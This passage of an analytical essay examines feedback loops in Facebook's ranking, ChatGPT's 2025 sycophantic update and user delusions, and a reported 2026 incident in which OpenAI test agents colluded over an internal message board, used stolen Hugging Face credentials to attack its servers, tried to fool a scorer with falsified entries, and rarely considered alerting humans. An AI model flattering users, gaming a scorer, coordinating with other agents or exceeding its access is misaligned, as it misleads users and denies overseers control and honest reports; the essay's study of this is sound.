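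Employees had just over a month to choose the weights. According to Metz, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society noted that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

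Facebook said it had tested several strengths of the formula on a subset of users before the launch. Such a test can measure how users respond to a different order of posts, but not what newspapers and political parties will write once the new order applies to their whole audience, because they have no reason to change their posts for a small test.

### How each side adapted

In 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the number of original personal posts had been falling for years. Hagey and Horwitz report that employees feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave a different reason for the change in public, citing research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends. He may well have believed this, since an internal training video gave both an ethical and a commercial reason.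 The change worked commercially, as tests in August 2018 showed that comments were falling more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved.

The formula also rewarded users' attraction to conflict. A November 2018 Facebook memo found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, received more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The author looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. This evidence dates from after the change, but people were interested in quarrels long before Facebook existed.

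Publishers relied on Facebook for readers, and many lost traffic in 2018. BuzzFeed's fell 13 per cent in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, and the right-wing site Breitbart's fell 46 per cent. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best, citing a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". People shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race or criticism of BuzzFeed for publishing it. News videos and articles about animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, but his admission that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform" was also unflattering to BuzzFeed.

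Political parties attacked one another before 2018, but one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative. This fits the strict definition of amplification, because the party already published negative posts and Facebook's formula led it to publish proportionally more. However, the figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties have a motive to blame a technology company for their attacks.

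Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. If one party gains readers by attacking, a rival that posts about housing policy appears lower in the feed, so it has a reason to attack too. Metz quotes the Spanish parties' complaint of being "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". More attacks also gave users more to argue about, and their arguments raised the scores of further attacks.

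This is the same kind of cross-link as the one between hasty editors and suspicious readers, but nobody has measured its strength on Facebook. The available statistics are only weak evidence of it. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes alone could explain the rise. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated news on Facebook about a year after the ranking change, but warned that this might have happened without it.

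### What Facebook's staff knew

In 2017, when Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." The employee had identified part of the problem but did not mention that political parties might rewrite their campaigns, which nobody is known to have predicted before the launch.

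By April 2019, Facebook's researchers had reported the complaints from Poland and Spain, and a data scientist had proposed limiting how far posts spread among people with no connection to the original author. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for what happened after the first year. In spring 2020, the company reduced the extra points it gave posts about politics and health for being likely to do well as people passed them on. Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, then proposed extending this to other posts. Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the proxy measure it was meant to correct.

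The angry emoji had a similar history. Employees proposed cutting its weight in 2019, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. It set the weight to zero in September 2020. According to Merrill and Oremus, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. The company had apparently feared a decline that this change did not cause. But people clicked the angry emoji only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so reducing the weight of comments would probably have been a much bigger step.

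The scoring system also weakened Facebook's moderation. The company could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, and since the average post scored a few hundred, this was usually enough to bury it. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed. This was a small emergent failure, because the scoring and the halving each worked as designed and caused the problem only in combination.

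### Experiments on ranked feeds

The documents show what Facebook rewarded, but they do not show that users came to dislike their political opponents more. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Researchers have tested later ranking systems on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X).

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined what Twitter's ranking added to people's own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets collected for them, in random order.

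The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, and readers felt slightly worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17 standard deviations. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study did not measure whether these feelings lasted.

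Users said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Measuring what people respond to is different from measuring what they say they want, and this problem also affects chatbots trained on users' approval. But ranking by stated wishes has its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

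Seeing angrier posts does not necessarily change a person's attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the change had no measurable effect on polarisation over three months. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change attitudes either. Facebook's data scientists had blamed reshares for amplifying angry posts, which may still be true even if seeing fewer of those posts for a few months has little effect on attitudes.

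Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only people's exposure to hostile posts. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that used a language model to identify political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension for one week moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group.

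People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues, who published the final version in *Science* in 2025, compare each effect to three years or slightly more of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. But the estimates are imprecise, and the warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure whether the effects lasted. People in all groups used X about equally, which suggests that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

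The newest of these experiments tested the effects of both starting and stopping use of a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current events. For example, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed people's dislike of the other party.

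The researchers also found a likely reason for this asymmetry. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and political activists, and some people who switched to it began following conservative activists. People who later turn the ranking off still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow. However, the result for switching the ranking on comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. That feed was not X's default, so they may differ from other users in ways nobody measured.

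### Why the results can be consistent

The four studies' findings do not conflict, because the studies did not all measure the same thing. Milli and colleagues measured the content of the feed and people's immediate reactions to it, while Guess and colleagues measured attitudes weeks or months later. Facebook's chronological feed also reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these effects could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed much less of the feed, but they cut people's exposure to the hostile posts by 91 per cent.

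Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for why turning off the ranking had no effect in 2020. The ranking may already have influenced whom people followed, in which case much of its effect would have remained. This does not explain why turning on X's ranking did not increase dislike of the other party. They suggest that such feelings are hard to change quickly, but Piccardi and colleagues changed them in a week. Perhaps X's ranking added too few of the most hostile posts to make a measurable difference, but that is a guess.

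By the 2020 election, Facebook had reduced the extra points for political posts that were likely to spread, and it had removed the angry emoji's weight that September. A null result from that period is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the 2018 formula.

Another limitation of all these experiments is that they changed the feeds of some users while parties and publishers went on writing for everyone else. A person with a chronological feed in 2020 could still see posts from parties that had learned to attack. The experiments therefore cannot measure how strongly parties and publishers influence users and are influenced by them, which is especially important for the argument about amplified traits.

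A better test would change the ranking in whole countries chosen at random. Facebook did something similar in 2018, when it gave 11 countries a mixture of the new formula and more recommended video. But it chose the countries based on how people there used Facebook, so comparing them with the rest of the world could mislead.

Good evidence indicates that Twitter's ranking showed people more hostile posts than they would have seen based only on whom they chose to follow. Moderate evidence indicates that such posts make people slightly colder towards their opponents, at least briefly. It is unknown whether Facebook's 2018 change made whole countries more hostile, but the parties' testimony is the best reason to suspect that it did.

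### A platform of simulated users

Some of the amplification may come from the network of followers rather than the ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) studied this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by building a small platform with 500 users, all played by a language model. Each user had a profile based on American election survey data, including party, age, religion and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. They ran the simulation five times.

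The users sorted themselves by party. The researchers' index of division averaged −0.84, meaning that only about 8 per cent of the links between users crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these patterns can arise without a recommendation algorithm. That is only partly right, because half of each user's feed consisted of widely reposted posts by people the user did not follow, a simple form of ranking. In another version, the researchers replaced these posts with the newest ones. Users remained just as divided by party, so the echo chambers did not depend on ranking by popularity. But the most popular user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203, so the ranking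 had caused much of the inequality in followers. The link between partisanship and popularity became stronger, which the researchers had not expected.

A network can amplify hostility through reposts alone. A repost shows a message to the reposter's followers, some of whom then follow the original author. If people tend to repost what makes them angry, angry authors gradually gain larger audiences.

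The researchers tried five other remedies, and only one substantially weakened the advantage of partisan users. It favoured posts that showed empathy and reasoning. This raised the share of links across party lines to about 13 per cent, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing users more posts from the other party had little effect because they still engaged mostly with their own side. Hiding follower counts or biographies did not help much either.

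The effects of the algorithm are therefore hard to separate from those of the network. On X, the ranking changed whom people followed, which then influenced what they saw. Reposting is also a technology, and a company decides whether to offer it and how easy to make it. The distinction still matters for regulation, because a law requiring chronological feeds would leave existing follower networks in place.

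A simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that the same rules cause it on a real platform. The language model may also have learned from its training text how partisans are supposed to behave, so when it plays a committed Democrat, it may follow other Democrats more consistently than a real person would. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but this is limited reassurance because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real data and call their findings a starting point.

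They also measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone's opinions changed. Their platform had no publishers that needed traffic and no parties trying to win an election, so it could not reproduce the change the Polish party described.

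## ChatGPT's flattery and users' delusions

Facebook inferred what people valued from their clicks and comments, and OpenAI used a similar signal to train ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT then used. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with and praise users more than the facts justified. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

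By then, some people had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's account explains fairly well how the model came to flatter users, but it is much harder to establish whether the flattery caused the delusions.

### How users' approval entered the training

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of writing. OpenAI then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

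The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

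Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the approval signal gives them 5 and 9. If approval has a share w of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

2(1 − w) − 4w = 2 − 6w.

Suppose w starts at 0 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.2. After either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 points, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would approve both. After both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 points and training begins to favour it.

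### What the tests missed

OpenAI tested the combined model on standard sets of questions, checked its safety, and asked experienced staff to talk to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The scores were good and the users liked the model. But the safety tests focused mainly on malicious users. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

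The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault because it measured users' approval, which training had rewarded the model for winning. OpenAI's expert testers were its closest equivalent to the nuclear warning centres' independent sensors, and some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

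The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, as reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight than its testers' doubts.

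The flattery was only partly an emergent failure, because although tests of the separate changes could not reveal it, people who tried the whole model noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI was less prepared for the possible consequences. It admitted it had not focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

Withdrawing the update did not solve the problem, because the March version that replaced it was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up after a single answer, but it could still mislead, since a person with a comforting delusion may be satisfied for months.

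### How a belief and its replies strengthen each other

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) recounts both cases and reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

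Some of these episodes began before the April update, so the update cannot have caused them, though it may have made matters worse for a few days. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe, according to The Star's 2025 reprint of the same investigation.

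People wanted to be agreed with long before chatbots existed. Chandra and colleagues point to King Lear, whom flatterers drive to ruin, and to subordinates who tell powerful people only what they want to hear. Few people could afford a courtier, but ChatGPT made agreement cheap and available at any hour.

Loneliness is harder to document as a cause. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites surveys which found that almost a third of American teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, and that nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. These surveys don't measure loneliness, since people may also use a chatbot because it is free or they are embarrassed to ask a friend. But someone with few friends has fewer people who might challenge a strange idea.

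OpenAI's wish for growth affected which version of ChatGPT people received. The employees' account of HH shows that daily return visits counted in its favour. Longreads (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user". He is describing an incentive. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted deluded customers, and the company withdrew the update within days when the flattery became obvious.

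These traits can reinforce each other because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user suggests that a coincidence has a hidden meaning and the chatbot agrees, both messages influence the next reply. If the user then states the belief more firmly, the chatbot has more text to agree with. A memory feature can carry parts of this history into later conversations, so starting a new one does not necessarily stop the process. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

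Isolation adds another feedback loop. When Torres cut himself off from his family, he lost people who might have contradicted the chatbot, so more of what he heard was the chatbot agreeing with him. Both he and Brooks came to suspect that it was flattering them, but their delusions continued to grow.

### How people absorb an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot measured how a small bias passes from people to an AI and back to other people. They showed 50 volunteers groups of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad than happy, but the volunteers answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65 per cent of new groups of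 faces as sad.

The system amplified the bias because the volunteers' answers were inconsistent. If 53 of every 100 training answers are "sad" and the pictures do little to help predict which ones, a system can maximise its score by always answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the system on random answers with the same small imbalance. It then classified every group as sad. When they trained it on mostly accurate answers with that imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

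Fifty new volunteers then judged faces, first alone and then with the AI. In the second part, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could change their own. The researchers focused mainly on the initial answers in this part, because a change in these would show that people had absorbed the bias and were not just copying the AI. The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the AI.

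| Share of groups judged "sad" | Chain with an AI | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteers | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from their answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New volunteers, judging alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New volunteers, while seeing the others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

By the last round with the AI, the new volunteers were answering "sad" 61 per cent of the time before they saw its answer. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, volunteers changed their own in 32 per cent of disagreements, so the label accounted for much of the deference to the AI.

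The study is good evidence that people pick up an AI's bias without noticing, but it does not test sycophancy, because the AI gave the same answer regardless of who was using it. Nobody retrained the AI on the last group's answers either, so the experiment did not complete the feedback loop.

It also shows that an AI can improve judgement. In a separate task, volunteers estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm influenced them just as much in the wrong direction, but they thought it had influenced them less.

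### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested sycophancy by putting three sets of questions and statements to 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and counting how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people, though the details suggest that this is a difference in percentage points. For general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39 per cent of the time, and the average model was 48 points higher, at about 87 per cent.

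The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate of zero exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers chose only posts that had lost the vote, and individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with the majority. The finding held when Cheng and colleagues used paid online workers' judgements as the baseline instead.

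In response to statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the user's action in 47 per cent of the replies that clearly endorsed or rejected it. A typical model gave such a clear verdict on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the action in roughly one in ten of all the statements, which is still troubling.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical. They exchanged eight rounds of messages, then rated their views on scales from 1 to 7.

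After these conversations, people who had used the sycophantic version felt about one point (25 per cent) more strongly than the other group that they were in the right, and were half a point (10 per cent) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at up to 62 and 28 per cent. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

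None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Adding one would be hard, because the researchers had found that users often took a neutral reply as approval. The experiments also measured intentions shortly after the conversation, not whether anyone later made up with a friend.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the conversations about real quarrels they were 13 per cent more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. This supports OpenAI's explanation of the April update, because a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval will tend to make it more agreeable even if nobody asks for that. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the quarrel just as much, which suggests that warning labels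 will not solve the problem.

### How a perfect reasoner can end up wrong

To test whether a flattering chatbot can mislead even someone who isn't gullible, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who never makes an error of reasoning. She wants to know which of two claims is true and starts with no preference. In each round she states an opinion, favouring one claim more often as she becomes more confident of it. The chatbot has two relevant facts and reports one. She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

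Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true claim and a 40 per cent chance of supporting the false one, so it multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If a user saw twelve more facts for the false claim than for the true one, the false claim's odds would rise to 1.5^12, about 130 to 1, and she would be more than 99 per cent sure of it.

An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, so in the long run the evidence leads the user to the truth, whereas a sycophantic one picks whichever fact supports the opinion she has just stated. If it can report only true facts and she has stated the false claim, it fails to find support only when both facts favour the true one, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. It can therefore support her in the other 64 per cent of rounds. If it can invent facts, it can always support her. The table, calculated from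 these settings, shows how often a reply would support the false claim after she states it.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot that reports only true facts | Chatbot that can invent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 52% | 70% |
| 100% | 64% | 100% |

A user who keeps stating a false claim becomes more confident of it on average once about 42 per cent of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, if it reports only true facts, or about 17 per cent if it can invent them. Because the user starts undecided, a few misleading facts that come up early by chance make her more likely to state the false claim, and the chatbot then finds more support for it.

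Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With a chatbot that always flattered and could invent facts, half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of a false claim. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became this certain significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the danger but did not remove it.

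The user in these simulations reasoned perfectly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was impartial, and that mistake caused most of the damage. The researchers also simulated a user who knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and used the conversation to estimate how sycophantic this one was. She was deceived much less often. If the chatbot could invent facts, it was most dangerous to her at moderate levels of sycophancy, because constant agreement made its sycophancy obvious. A chatbot that reported only true facts was more dangerous to her than one that invented them, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

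Probability theory limits this remaining risk. A reasoner who correctly understands how the chatbot works and starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the false claim, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The paper's title therefore sounds more alarming than its result for informed users. But real users do not reason perfectly, and Chandra and colleagues quote Altman's remark that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. The simulation shows that a delusion can grow without foolishness, but it has no human data and cannot show how often this happens.

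### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a medical diagnosis. It covers both people who become obsessed with a supposed discovery and people who need hospital treatment. The news roundup *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto who came to believe he was living in a simulation and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. Chandra and colleagues cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. Lawsuits are allegations, though, and journalists tend to report the most extreme cases.

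In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every million weekly users, that means about 700, 1,500 and 1,500 people, with some overlap.

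OpenAI warned that the figures could change materially, because small errors matter when a condition is rare. In an invented example, 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else would report about 700 cases, of which 400 are real and about 300 are false. If the true number were 1,400, a detector that missed half of the real cases and raised no false alarms would also report 700. OpenAI's estimate is compatible with either situation.

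Even an exact count would not show what caused the symptoms. People have psychotic episodes without chatbots, and some of them will use ChatGPT during one, just as they use search engines. The figure is also hard to compare with rates in the general population, because signs in a week's messages are not a diagnosis.

In a clinical case report, a psychiatrist can include details that usage data lack, such as when the symptoms began, whether the patient was sleeping or taking drugs, and what the chatbot wrote. But a single patient has no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether that person would have become ill without the chatbot. The cause is hard to isolate even in Torres's case. He had no history of mental illness, but he was taking ketamine, which can distort a person's sense of reality on its own. He increased his dose on the chatbot's advice, so the drug may be an alternative explanation,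 part of the harm the chatbot did, or both.

Long conversations with a chatbot may also be a symptom of an illness that has already begun. Someone in the early stages may lose sleep, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, and the conversations could still make the illness worse. Researchers could learn more by following similar people who use chatbots different amounts and recording who was already unwell at the start. They could also compare users' messages before, during and after the April update, which changed ChatGPT's behaviour for reasons unrelated to any user's health. OpenAI's October estimates do not include such a comparison, and the update may have been too brief to show an effect.

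The evidence best supports the claim that agreement from a chatbot makes people surer of views they already hold. Torres's experience makes it plausible that such agreement sometimes worsens a delusion. It is unknown whether, or how often, chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI has reported progress since GPT-4o. In October 2025 it asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found that GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52 per cent fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer about emotional dependence. The company estimated that its latest models behaved reliably more than 95 per cent of the time in difficult long conversations.

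A 39 per cent reduction leaves 61 per cent of the undesirable answers in place. The failure rate should be much lower in ordinary use than in these tests, because OpenAI chose conversations in which models were likely to fail. It is credible that the answers improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the company designed the tests and marked some of them automatically, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

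These results do not establish how sycophantic chatbots were in late 2026. The study by Cheng and colleagues appeared in *Science* in March 2026, but it tested GPT-4o and other models of that generation, which companies have since largely replaced. OpenAI's comparison is a year old, covers one company, and concerns emergencies, where a flattering answer is easiest to recognise. In OpenAI's example of an improved answer, ChatGPT reassures a frightened user that no aircraft can steal his thoughts. A model that responds well in that situation can still tell someone who has treated a friend badly that he did nothing wrong.

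## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

A little over a year after the flattering version of ChatGPT, which had learned to win users' approval, OpenAI was testing agents that had learned to get high scores. In July 2026, about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

The two main accounts were both published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and it could remove confidential details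 from their report. Most of their roughly 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote were far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known security flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 95 per cent of those that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

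Many of the tasks had no solution. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the intended flaw cannot be exploited in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages in an internal system that all the agents used, and it asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent had obtained working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, which gave them extensive access to Hugging Face's servers and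 a limited amount of private data.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, while OpenAI was still unaware of its part in it. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's research systems, where they eventually gained administrator access. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and learned that they had already been revoked.

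OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and locked away the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account in late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### What the agents were after

The agents' motive seemed simple at first. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

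METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and these efforts led to the attack. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained falsified entries, apparently small tests of a way to deceive the scorer.

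METR inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This text is evidence of what guides a model's next step, but it may be incomplete, and it does not show that the model feels anything. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 expressed both. When METR's software had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications closely. Stronger evidence for METR's conclusion is that the agents already had the flags, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them.

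Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

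### Whose trait was it?

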